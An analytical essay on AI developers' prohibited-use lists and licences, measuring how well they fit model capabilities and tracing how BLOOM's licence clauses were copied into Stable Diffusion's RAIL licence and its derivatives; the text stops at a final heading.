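# Do Prohibited-Use Lists Match What AI Models Can Do?

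## What is a prohibited-use list, and what would it mean for one to fit a model?

A prohibited-use list states what people may not do with a developer's AI model. Typical entries cover fraud, harassment, malware, weapons and the sexual exploitation of children. The list is the core of an acceptable use policy (AUP), a binding document that usually also lets the developer punish users who break it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collects the AUPs of 30 companies and research groups that build foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

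Schools, employers, libraries and websites had AUPs long before AI developers did. Most of those policies restrict what a person puts into a system, whereas the worry with generative models is mainly about what comes out. Klyman finds the best precedent in policies for 3D printers. Some public libraries forbid patrons to print swastikas or ghost guns (untraceable home-made firearms). A librarian can work out fairly easily what a 3D printer can make, but it is hard to work out what an AI model can do, and whether a list of bans suits the model depends on that.

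### Where the list appears and what makes it binding

Some developers, such as the image company Midjourney and the voice company Eleven Labs, include their prohibited-use list in their general terms of service. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a standalone policy. Meta and the research coalition BigScience put their restrictions in the licence that comes with the model.

A standalone policy binds users only if another document makes it part of a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, are a contract with the user that includes the company's *Usage Policy* by reference. The *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs, including people who use Anthropic's chatbot Claude directly and customers of other firms that have built Claude into their products. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation. Google's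 *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the Google products that refer to it. Google's separate list for its downloadable health models, the *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), also covers models that other people derive from them.

Licences matter most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training, also called parameters) anybody can download and run outside the developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user who breaks its rules, but a company that has released the weights can only threaten to sue. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) argues for putting use restrictions into the licences of models and code, an approach called RAIL, for Responsible AI License. The owner uses its intellectual property rights to permit use on listed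 conditions, and can sue for breach of contract or infringement if a licensee breaks them.

That threat may be weak. Klyman points out that developers can see little of what people do with a copy of a model on their own machines, and it is still unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. Contractor and colleagues expect licences to deter companies anyway, because corporate lawyers check licence terms before their firms adopt a tool. Klyman agrees about companies but doubts that AUPs change individuals' behaviour much.

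Model cards can resemble AUPs, but they aren't binding. A developer publishes a model card alongside a model to describe it, including its intended uses and the uses the developer considers out of scope. In the card for its music generator MusicGen-Large, Meta tells people not to create music that others would foreseeably find disturbing or offensive. But Meta released the model under a standard non-commercial licence with no list of forbidden uses, so a user who ignores that advice doesn't violate an AUP.

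A model behaviour policy sets rules for the model, whereas an AUP sets rules for its users. Developers enforce a behaviour policy by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by adding a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Behaviour policies usually cover more than AUPs. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text.

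### Can, will and may

Modality is the kind of input or output a model handles, such as text, images, sound, video, protein sequences or robot commands. Capability is what the model can do when someone makes a serious effort to get its best work. Modality limits capability, but more loosely than one might expect, so knowing what type of model one has is a poor substitute for testing it. A model that outputs only text cannot itself produce a cloned voice. But when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported a test of predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its general-purpose models beat sophisticated models built specifically for protein work, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

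What a model can do, what it will do when asked, and what its user may do are three separate things. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so their capabilities are identical. They differ in what they will do when asked, because Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Fable is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

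The uses a policy permits are not always the ones a model's safeguards let through. Anthropic's AUP allows a security tester to look for flaws in a computer system with the owner's consent. Fable has the skill to help, but its safeguards may still block the request. Such users can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's verification programme. The company tuned the June version cautiously enough to catch some harmless requests, and it says in its AUP that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". The reverse is just as common. Anthropic forbids users to submit AI-assisted work without proper permission, but a student who asks for an essay will normally get one, since the request need not reveal what the student plans to do with it.

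So a refusal is weak evidence about what a model can do or what its user may do. Asking whether a prohibited-use list fits a model means comparing what users are allowed to do with what the model is able to do, leaving aside for now what the model is willing to do.

Use-based governance means rules that depend on what someone does with a model, such as an acceptable use policy (AUP). Capability-based governance means rules that depend on what a model can do, whoever uses it. For example, a developer might require stronger safeguards once a model passes a set level of measured ability.

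### A test of fit

Let P be the set of uses that a list specifically forbids, and C the set of harmful uses that the model can materially help with. Whether help is material depends on what people could get without the model, because a model that repeats what any search engine would find adds little. The added help is usually called uplift, which Anthropic explains as help towards serious harm that malicious actors could not have got from other sources. Any harmful use then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is in P and whether it is in C.

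| | The model can materially help (in C) | The model cannot materially help (outside C) |
|---|---|---|
| **The list forbids it (in P)** | The ban applies | Inapplicable restriction |
| **No specific clause forbids it (outside P)** | Uncovered capability | No clause needed |

Anthropic's ban on exploiting software vulnerabilities without authorisation belongs in the top left, since the company says its strongest models excel at exploiting vulnerabilities. A ban on imitating a real person's voice is an inapplicable restriction if the model it covers outputs only protein sequences. If the same protein model could help someone make a virus more transmissible, but its list covered only harassment, fraud and fake voices, that would be an uncovered capability. The bottom right holds harms that the model cannot further and the developer has not mentioned, such as forged photographs for the protein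 model.

Two shares summarise the fit. With vertical bars standing for the number of items in a set, they are:

Share of inapplicable restrictions = |P outside C| / |P|

Share of uncovered capabilities = |C outside P| / |C|

Both shares are zero when the list names every harmful use the model can materially help with and no others. In information retrieval terms, they are one minus precision and one minus recall. If a developer publishes no list, P is empty, so the share of inapplicable restrictions is undefined and the share of uncovered capabilities is 100% for any model that can do harm. xAI's Grok-1 has an empty P because xAI released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without use restrictions.

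In an invented example, a developer releases a voice-cloning model and prohibits 20 uses of it. Testers find that the model materially helps with 12 harmful uses, 8 of which are on the list. So 12 of the 20 restrictions (60%) are inapplicable, and 4 of the 12 harmful capabilities (33%) are not covered by the list.

Suppose the developer then copies ten more clauses from a chatbot's policy into the list, and one happens to name a use the list had missed. The list now has 30 entries, of which 9 apply. The inapplicable share rises to 70% (21 of 30), and the uncovered share falls to 25% (3 of 12). A developer can lower the uncovered share just by writing a longer list, so neither figure means much without the other.

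### Limits of the scheme

Some clauses don't belong in P. Alibaba Cloud's licence for its model Qwen-VL excludes firms with more than 100 million users, which is a commercial term unrelated to harm. A less clear case is the rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that forbids customers to train substitute models on OpenAI's outputs. The rule protects the business, but OpenAI also gives the safety reason that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards.

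Bans on things a model does badly are a bigger difficulty. Contractor and colleagues took the published fact sheets of five small IBM models and drafted licence clauses from each model's documented weaknesses. One model forecast the weather using data from the northeastern United States and performed very poorly elsewhere, so their clause forbids forecasts for anywhere else. Another captioned images and always gave an answer, even for objects that were not in its training data, so they drafted a ban on using it to identify things for people with impaired vision. These clauses follow their models more closely than most, but the formula would count them as inapplicable because the model cannot do the forbidden thing well. The danger is that somebody will trust a bad output. The two shares make sense only for bans on misuse, and bans on misplaced reliance should be counted separately.

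The size of P also depends on how finely the prohibited uses are divided. OpenAI covers weapons in one line, while Anthropic uses six bullet points. To make the lists comparable, Klyman grouped clauses from all 30 policies into categories, putting two clauses in the same category only if their wording was nearly identical. But a count of categories still gives spam the same weight as biological weapons. Not every customer faces the same P, either. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers, so a count based on the public list describes what ordinary users face.

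Catch-all clauses make P even harder to define. Anthropic forbids users to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations", OpenAI bans "illicit activities, goods, or services", and all 30 policies that Klyman collected prohibit unlawful content in some general form. Klyman says these clauses make policies more comprehensive because they cover risks that nobody listed and keep up as the law changes. In the voice-cloning example, suppose that three of the four uncovered uses are crimes. Counting the catch-all would lower the uncovered share from 33% to 8%. P as defined above includes only specific clauses, so an "uncovered" use is one that the developer has not named. It may still be banned under a catch-all, but a user would have to know the law to see that.

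Models can help with a use to varying degrees, and where to draw the line between material and trivial help is a judgement. Suppose the voice model improves only slightly on ordinary editing software in five of the eight uses where list and capability overlap. A stricter tester would remove those five from C. The inapplicable share would rise from 60% to 85% (17 of 20) and the uncovered share from 33% to 57% (4 of 7), with no change to the model or the list. A figure for either share is therefore of little use unless its author also states where they drew the line.

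C can also change, because further training and tools can add abilities. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, equipped with protein-design and bioinformatics software and working without human assistance, matched or beat skilled human operators at designing candidate drugs. Connecting a model to other machines can add abilities too. Meta's policy for Llama 2 forbids uses related to operating heavy machinery. Llama 2 only writes text, but Klyman describes how a robotics company might use it to turn transcribed speech into commands for a robot, and the clause would then apply. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can make such changes without telling the developer. Strictly speaking, then, C belongs to a model together with its tools and any later training, so a list that fits at release may stop fitting even if nobody edits it.

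## What do published lists prohibit, and how alike are they?

Klyman's 2024 survey is the natural baseline because it covers 30 developers, while later comparisons cover five or six. Klyman read the policies line by line and identified 127 categories of prohibited use. In a second pass, Klyman scored each policy 1 for every category it names and 0 for every one it doesn't.

A single line of a policy can fill several cells in the grid. An older version of Anthropic's policy bans content for "fraudulent activities, scams, phishing, or malware", and the grid lists fraud, scams and malware as separate categories. Because only near-identical wording counts as a match, two developers who forbid the same thing in different words can look as though they differ. Klyman calls the exercise largely an effort to capture the language developers use, and the counts are best read as a record of that language.

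Of the 30 developers in the survey, 20 have a flagship model that produces text, four have a multimodal flagship (with more than one kind of output), three have an image model, two have a video model and one has an audio model. Twelve of the 30 release their flagship's weights. The sample includes only developers that have a list. Klyman notes that a Stanford database documents more than 75 developers of foundation models, and that many of those outside the survey have no acceptable use policy.

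### What most lists share

| Prohibited use | Developers that name it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Child harm, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Plagiarism | 4 |

The most common bans cover harms that social media companies were already fighting before generative AI. Weapons, which could do the most damage, appear on fewer than a quarter of the lists.

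More developers explicitly prohibit misinformation than child sexual abuse, and Klyman takes this as a sign that some companies respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Differences in legality may also explain at least part of the gap. Child sexual abuse material is illegal, so every policy's catch-all ban on unlawful content already covers it. Much misinformation is legal, so a developer who wants to forbid it has to name it.

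The same heading can cover different rules. AI21 Labs and Inflection, two makers of text models, ban misinformation outright. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, bans only verifiable disinformation spread to cause harm. Adept, DeepSeek and Together broadly forbid some kinds of sexual content, whereas Meta and Mistral forbid only content related to prostitution or sexual violence. The Chinese developers Baidu and DeepSeek forbid content that subverts state power or undermines the state's religious policy. Those clauses closely follow Chinese regulatory guidance, so they reflect where the developer is based rather than what its model can do.

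Rules that protect the developer's own business are about as common as any other prohibition. Of the 30 developers, six forbid users to train other models on their outputs, and Klyman counts 16 more that forbid using the model to build a competing service. In total, 22 developers have one of these rules, compared with 21 that name child harm.

### Long lists and short ones

Anthropic's list covers 69 of the 127 categories, and TII's covers six. OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian maker of language models, cover 46 each, Stability AI and Meta 44 each, and Mistral 38. The Chinese developer 01.ai covers 11, and the American company Together covers seven.

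Developers who release their weights average 24.5 prohibited uses and those who don't average 20, by Klyman's figures. That is surprising at first, because a developer who has given away the weights has the least power to enforce anything. Klyman suggests three reasons:

- Open developers often adopt Responsible AI Licenses, which come with a sizeable standard set of restrictions.
- Many open developers have no AUP at all and so drop out of the average, while the closed group includes small companies without large legal teams.
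- A ban that the developer can't enforce against individuals costs it little to add.

All three are plausible, but the survey doesn't establish that open developers forbid more than closed ones. The longest closed lists have 69, 46 and 46 entries, and Klyman names Reka (15), Writer (14) and Perplexity (12) as the developers with the shortest lists. If those are the three shortest closed lists, the other 12 have at least 15 entries each, and the average for all 18 is at least 21.2. So either the published average of 20 is too low or some closed lists are shorter than the text suggests. Even if the gap of 4.5 is correct, it is small compared with the standard deviations within each group, which are 13.5 (open) and 15.1 (closed).

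A list's length also depends partly on how it is drafted. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced a rewrite that simplified the language and added examples, including phishing, malware and intimate images made without consent. Google said the update introduced no new policies, but someone applying the survey's wording rule could still count more prohibitions afterwards than before.

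### How similar is similar?

To compare two developers, Klyman uses the simple matching coefficient, the share of the 127 categories on which both have the same value. Two 1s count as agreement, and so do two 0s. If one list has m entries, the other has n, and they share k of them, then:

Simple matching = (127 − m − n + 2k) / 127

The similarity score counts two developers as agreeing on a category when neither lists it, so short lists can score as similar even if they share nothing. For example, if TII's list of six and Together's list of seven had no categories in common, the two developers would differ on 13 categories and match on the other 114, which neither lists. Their score would be 114/127, or about 0.90.

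The Jaccard index leaves shared zeros out. It divides the number of entries on both lists by the number on at least one of them:

Jaccard = k / (m + n − k)

| Pair of lists | Entries | Shared | Simple matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII and Together, if they share nothing | 6 and 7 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| TII and Together, if they share one ban | 6 and 7 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Two invented lists of average length | 25 and 25 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
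| Anthropic and Cohere, at the most they can share | 69 and 46 | 32 | just under 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Anthropic and TII, if Anthropic's list contains all of TII's | 69 and 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The Anthropic and Cohere row is inferred from Klyman's report that the two companies score below 0.6 with each other, which, given the lengths of their lists, means they share at most 32 bans. That is still far more than the most TII and Together could share. Yet under simple matching, TII and Together look nearly identical, while Anthropic and Cohere look very different.

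In the survey, Klyman finds similarity scores above 0.9 among BigCode and BigScience, which are research coalitions, and Databricks, a data company. Klyman says all three draw on Responsible AI Licenses with identical or nearly identical terms, so their lists really are alike. Baidu and DeepSeek also cluster together, which fits their common source in Chinese guidance. A high score means less in the third cluster, Reka, TII and Together, because one shared ban would be enough to put TII and Together above 0.9. Reka's list is longer, so it would need to share at least five bans with TII to reach the same score.

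At the other end, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI each score 0.7 or less with at least 15 other developers. Klyman acknowledges that this is partly because their lists are the longest. The practical concern behind the measure is still fair, because a cloud company that wanted to enforce every developer's rules would have to apply several quite different sets. Amazon Web Services, for example, distributes models from seven of the surveyed developers, and Anthropic's policy scores below 0.6 with each of the other six.

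A zero usually means only that some other developer thought of a ban that this one didn't, and even a list of average length has zeros for more than four-fifths of the categories. Some shared zeros do reflect agreement, as when two developers both decide to allow political campaigning. The score also depends on which other developers are in the sample. Adding one with 50 bans that nobody else has would raise the score for TII and Together from 0.90 to 0.93 without any change to either list.

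The Jaccard index also has a weakness, as the last row of the table shows. Even if Anthropic prohibited everything that TII prohibits, the index would be only 0.09, because Anthropic prohibits so much else. The index is the better measure of whether two developers wrote similar lists, but a poor measure of whether a user who obeys one list would also comply with the other.

### Do the lists follow what the model produces?

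If developers wrote their lists around what their models can do, developers of image, video or audio models would prohibit different uses from developers of text models. Klyman expects some difference, noting that a ban on generating malware is less necessary for image models. For five kinds of use, the survey names every developer with an explicit ban, so we can group those developers by what their models produce.

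| Prohibited use | Text (20) | Multimodal (4) | Image, video or audio (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Weapons | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Illicit drugs | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Legal and financial advice | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Eating disorders | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these differences look tailored to what each kind of model produces. Legal advice and instructions for making drugs come as text, and none of the six image, video and audio developers mentions either. Half of those six forbid political content, compared with a quarter of the text developers, and a fake picture of a candidate is an obvious danger. It is harder to explain why only text developers mention eating disorders, since images can promote extreme thinness at least as well as words can.

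The numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. If five drug bans fell at random among 30 developers, they would miss all six image, video and audio developers about 30% of the time. Three or more of the nine political bans would fall on those six about 24% of the time. Long lists also make the pattern harder to interpret. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI appear in many rows because they name many uses, and none of the three counts as an image, video or audio developer. Stability AI, the only image, video or audio developer with a weapons clause, also has one of the longest lists.

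Individual clauses are more informative. The best candidate for a tailored rule comes from Eleven Labs, the only audio developer in the survey. It forbids customers to "trick or mislead us or other users", especially to learn account information such as passwords. Klyman suggests that the company may have had voice-cloning scams in mind. The wording makes that doubtful, because the victim of a typical voice scam gets a call from what sounds like a relative or a bank and need not be Eleven Labs or one of its users. The clause reads more like a rule that any website with user accounts might have.

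Adobe, which makes the image generator Firefly, shows the same mixture. Its guidelines for generative AI forbid content that violates other people's copyright, trademark or publicity rights, which suits a tool that can imitate an artist's style or a person's face. They also forbid schemes to inflate an account's view count, a rule about running an online community that would make equal sense if Adobe had no image model.

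One reason for the weak pattern is that many developers write one list for everything they make. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) applies to all the company's models, products and software, including copies that people host themselves. OpenAI gave more service-specific guidance in January 2024, then moved in October 2025 to what it calls a universal set of policies for its products and services. Company-wide lists are modality-blind almost by design, meaning that their wording stays the same whatever kind of output a model produces. The survey may also miss some tailoring to output type, because Klyman left out the extra policies that companies with a general AUP often write for particular models.

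A general list can still contain a clause aimed at one kind of output. OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice, without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned pornographic depictions of people. Its current successor, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), keeps that ban and adds one on "undressing or nudifying real persons", which is a much more exact description of what an image editor can do.

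### The lists since 2024

Two comparisons are more recent, though neither repeats the 2024 coding. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as collected in November 2025, under 15 broad headings. Anthropic covers all 15, OpenAI 13, Google ten, DeepSeek eight and xAI seven. All five cover illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform.

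Anthropic's perfect score is partly a result of the method. Davidson and colleagues started with Anthropic's terms because they were the most comprehensive, checked the other companies against them, and took their headings from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table therefore shows how far three other companies cover the subjects that Anthropic and OpenAI chose. It also gives the same mark to policies with very different amounts of detail. On child safety, OpenAI mentions grooming, dangerous challenges and shaming children about their bodies, while xAI's 2025 policy had one line against sexualising or exploiting children.

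The blank cells also need checking, because a reader would take them as evidence of a gap. The companies' own policies contradict several of them.

| Blank in the comparison | What the company's policy contains | Does the blank hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons | No weapons clause | Yes |
| xAI, weapons | A ban on developing bioweapons, chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction | No |
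| Google, computer systems | Bans on malware, phishing and disrupting other people's infrastructure | No |
| xAI, computer systems | Bans on hacking and phishing | No |
| Google, privacy | Bans on violating privacy rights and on tracking people without consent | No |
| OpenAI, sexually explicit content | Bans on sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and sexual material involving or shown to minors, but no general ban | Yes |

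Policy changes since November 2025 are unlikely to explain the errors, because Google's list dates from December 2024 and the weapons clause has the same wording in xAI's January 2025 policy and SpaceXSI's August 2026 policy. A rule that passing mentions don't count probably doesn't explain them either, since Davidson and colleagues credit xAI with a ban on fraud, which its policy mentions as briefly as hacking. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, the table is blank for DeepSeek on fraud, but they write that all five companies have some language about it. They also write that xAI had no terms on intimate images of adults made without consent, although its 2025 policy already banned pornographic depictions of people.

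Davidson and colleagues found no weapons clause in DeepSeek's terms, and neither did Klyman in 2024. However, DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026) date from March, four months after Davidson and colleagues collected the earlier version, so their finding applies only to the older terms.

Google's blank is accurate because its AUP has no weapons clause, but readers could wrongly infer that Google has overlooked the danger. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, a model behaviour policy, state that Gemini should not produce guides for building weapons. Ticks can also mislead, because the clauses they represent differ in scope. SpaceXSI's clause names only biological, chemical and mass-casualty weapons, whereas OpenAI's includes conventional weapons and also covers buying and using them.

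### Restrictions without a description of the service

Comparing lists doesn't show what users can learn about a model from the contract that restricts them. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined this for Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Mistral's Le Chat, from the position of a consumer in the European Union. They archived 21 documents in November 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and an adjudicator who had worked with legal terms settled the 86 disagreements by rechecking the text.

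All six services restrict both inputs and outputs. None of them clearly describes its features or functions. Pandit and colleagues also found that none of the terms specify which inputs and outputs are allowed or what the service is suitable for, so users learn only what is forbidden. Every provider makes users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the rules, but none offers guidance on how. All six may change the service without notice, though they promise 30 days' notice of changes to the terms.

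Pandit and colleagues read only documents that form part of the contract, so their finding does not cover marketing or most technical documentation. They note that developers publish model cards and system cards (longer reports on a model's tests and safeguards), but think it unreasonable to expect ordinary consumers to rely on them. The companies are therefore not necessarily hiding what their models can do, but they describe it in documents that do not bind them, while the contract binds users to the prohibitions.

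For the test of fit, a contract therefore supplies P, the prohibited uses, but almost nothing about C, the harmful uses that the model can materially help with. Readers can often guess from the type of product that a clause is irrelevant, as with a malware ban on a simple image generator. But they can't tell from the terms of a general chatbot whether the model can do what its weapons clause forbids, or how well.

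## What happens when one model's list is copied to a different kind of model?

Many prohibited-use lists were first written for a different model. The best-documented example is the licence for Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator, whose prohibitions came from the licence for BLOOM, a text model. Readers can trace each clause from BLOOM's licence to Stable Diffusion's through a third licence, dated between the two.

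### From text to images, clause by clause

BLOOM's licence, dated 19 May 2022, lists 13 forbidden uses (BigScience, 2022). According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), the BigScience coalition first considered banning commercial use, but found it hard to define and often a poor guide to the risk of harm. It instead listed specific uses, drawing on its participants' opinions, scientific evidence, the draft EU AI Act and BLOOM's own model card, so the list was at least partly about BLOOM.

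The licence for Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), followed on 22 August. CompVis is the German university research group that published the model. Ten of the licence's 11 forbidden uses repeat BLOOM's wording exactly, and the other only adds "and/or content" after "information".

| Use that BLOOM's licence forbids | In Stable Diffusion's licence? | Can an image generator help with it? |
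|---|---|---|
| Breaking any law | Yes | Yes (catch-all clause) |
| Exploiting or harming minors | Yes | Yes |
| Spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others | Yes, with "content" added | Yes |
| Spreading personal information that could be used to harm someone | Yes | To a degree |
| Publishing output without disclosing that a machine made it | **No** | Yes |
| Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Yes | Yes |
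| Impersonating others | **No** | Yes |
| Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights | Yes | No |
| Discriminating against or harming people because of their social behaviour or personality | Yes | Hardly |
| Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort people's behaviour harmfully | Yes | To a degree |
| Discriminating on legally protected grounds | Yes | To a degree |
| Giving medical advice and interpreting medical results | Yes | No |
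| Producing information for courts, police, immigration or asylum processes, such as predicting crime by "text profiling" | Yes | Not in the way the example describes |

The last column is a judgement about the model as CompVis released it, without further training.

The medical clause is the clearest mismatch. For BLOOM, it guards against people relying on wrong medical advice, which a text model can write confidently. Stable Diffusion creates a picture from a written prompt or alters an existing picture. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, it cannot render legible text, so it can't explain a blood test result or give other medical advice.

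An image generator can't predict crime by profiling someone from their writing, because that requires a model that reads documents and outputs a conclusion. But the crime-prediction clause covers any information produced for law enforcement, so it might stop a police officer from generating a suspect's face from a witness's description. If it does, that is probably an accident, since the wording is the same as in BLOOM's licence.

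BLOOM's list has 12 specific bans, not counting the catch-all, and a text model can produce the kind of output each one describes. Stable Diffusion's list has ten. Two of the ten (20%), on automated decisions and medicine, don't apply to an image generator. Counting the clauses on social behaviour and crime prediction as inapplicable too would raise the share to 40%. The two clauses dropped from BLOOM's list both concern things an image generator does well.

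### Where the two missing clauses went

On 18 August, four days before the date on Stable Diffusion's licence, BigScience (2022) completed the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a general version of BLOOM's licence meant for other kinds of model, including "multimodal generative models". BigScience kept both clauses but rewrote them with images in mind. The duty to disclose machine generation now covered images and code as well as text. The ban on impersonation now mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) and applied only where the person had not consented.

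So the two clauses were removed at the last step. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, confirms this in its FAQ. It describes Stable Diffusion's licence as an update of the general version with a new preamble and two use restrictions deleted, and says the drafters had text-to-image models in mind. It gives no reason for the deletions.

The group's accounts of where Stable Diffusion's licence came from don't quite agree. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which announced the general version, traces it to BLOOM's licence instead. The wording suggests that it came from the general version, because the phrase "information and/or content" appears in both of those but not in BLOOM's licence. The drafters may have shared an earlier draft, so this doesn't prove that CompVis saw the sentence about deepfakes. But BLOOM's licence and the general version both had a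 disclosure clause and an impersonation clause, so somebody removed those clauses whichever text they started from.

CompVis did address impersonation in its model card for Stable Diffusion, which lists "impersonating individuals without their consent" as a misuse. The preamble to the licence cites the model card as one of its influences. CompVis copied the card's section on misuse from the model card for DALL-E Mini, noting that it applied in the same way. DALL-E Mini is also an image generator, and the list copied from its card fits Stable Diffusion better than the list in the licence does.

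The rule against impersonation was binding for a while. Before the open release, CompVis gave the weights only to researchers, under a short licence that forbade them to distribute any content the card describes as misuse. Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* shows the open licence replacing the research one, which left the impersonation rule as only advice.

Several explanations are plausible, though none has any documentary support:

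- The same update added an invisible watermark to help viewers identify the images as machine-generated, so CompVis may have thought a disclosure duty unnecessary. But the watermark comes from the script that CompVis supplied for running the model, and anyone who runs the weights with other software can leave it out.
- The general version's disclosure clause applies "in any context". An illustrator would have had to label every book cover, and CompVis presented the model as a tool for artists.
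- A ban on depicting people without their consent would also have caught satire.

These are good reasons to narrow the two clauses, perhaps with an exception for obvious fiction or parody, but weaker reasons to omit both.

### Which remaining clauses still reach a deepfake?

Some deepfakes still break Stable Diffusion's licence. The invented cases below compare it with the general version.

| Invented case | General version (18 August) | Stable Diffusion's licence (22 August) |
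|---|---|---|
| A sexual image of an adult, posted to humiliate them | Banned as a deepfake | Banned as harassment |
| The same image, which its maker never shows to anyone | Probably banned as a deepfake | Unclear |
| A fake photograph of a politician under arrest, made to damage them | Banned as a deepfake | Banned as defamation or harmful false content |
| A fake photograph of an actor enjoying a soft drink, used in an advertisement | Banned as a deepfake | Banned only if local law protects the actor's likeness |
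| A fake photograph of a flood, posted as real by someone who means no harm | Banned because nobody disclosed that a machine made it | No specific clause |

Most of the surviving clauses depend on what the maker intended, what the image did to somebody, or what the local law is. The deleted clauses depended on whether the person had consented and whether the image carried a label, which are much easier to establish. An actor who finds their face in an advertisement can show that they never agreed to it. They would struggle to show that the advertiser meant to harm them or that a flattering picture disparaged them.

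Of the remaining clauses, the ban on spreading personal information is the most likely to cover the unclear case. It requires only that the information "can be used to harm an individual", regardless of the maker's intent, and a recognisable face might count as identifying information. However, the licence doesn't define that term, and BigScience wrote the clause for a model that might reveal somebody's address or phone number.

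Some of the prohibitions that still apply are also very broad. "Disparage" would cover an unflattering cartoon of a head of state, which is legal in many countries. The licence therefore bans some harmless pictures of real people, and it is unclear whether it bans some harmful ones.

The gap matters because Stable Diffusion could help with what its list prohibited. CompVis warned in the model card that faces might not come out properly, but also said the model could produce photo-realistic images. People soon used it to make realistic pornography, and Reddit banned several communities devoted to such images under its rule against intimate media made without consent.

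### How one list reaches thousands of models

CompVis was free to change BLOOM's list because Stable Diffusion isn't built from BLOOM. People who build on Stable Diffusion don't have that freedom. Its licence, like BLOOM's, contains an inheritance clause, which works in three steps:

1. The licence defines "derivatives" broadly. They include modified versions of the model, and also new models that somebody trains on its outputs to make them perform similarly.
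2. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative may choose their own licence, but must include the original use restrictions in it as an enforceable provision.
3. They must also require their own users to comply with the restrictions.

The RAIL Initiative compares this to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that modified versions must stay under the same terms. A derivative model's list must contain every entry in the original model's list, though its developer can add more. If a developer merges two models, the result must carry every entry from both lists.

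A model's capabilities can shrink, though. If a design studio retrains Stable Diffusion to produce only wallpaper patterns, the studio's licence must still forbid interpreting medical results and processing asylum claims. Conversely, a company that retrains the model to produce perfect likenesses of real people has no duty to add a ban on impersonation, because the original licence doesn't contain one.

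People whose use is restricted but harmless have one option, which is to ask the licensor for separate permission, as the RAIL Initiative advises. This works for a single company with a single use, but not for a hobbyist several steps down the chain who only wants a shorter list.

One licence in the ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, has an "SD variant" with a section of prohibited uses to make it compatible with Stable Diffusion's licence. The drafters recommend against the variant for anyone who isn't releasing a derivative of a Stable Diffusion model, so they evidently included the list only because the inheritance clause required it.

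*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) measured how widely such licences were used on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In January 2024, the site held 174,163 model repositories with a licence.

| Date | Repositories with a RAIL licence | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
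| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |

In 16 months, RAIL licences went from almost no use to being the second most common, behind the open-source licence Apache 2.0 at 38.1%. By number of downloads, they ranked only fourth. Text-to-image models were the most common type to carry a RAIL licence, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Much of the growth therefore came from people building on a few well-known models, so it is weak evidence of how many developers deliberately chose these restrictions.

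*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It reports RAIL licences at 12.1% and open-source licences at 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% of all 1.7 million would be more than a million. On that reading, the number of models with RAIL licences had nearly doubled since the earlier study, to about 79,000, while their share had halved. The paper describes the trend as increasing adoption, which is true of the number but not of the share. The share may have fallen by more than these figures show, because the later study counts any licence with use restrictions as RAIL, while the earlier one counted Meta's Llama 2 licence separately.

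### Why developers copy when nobody makes them

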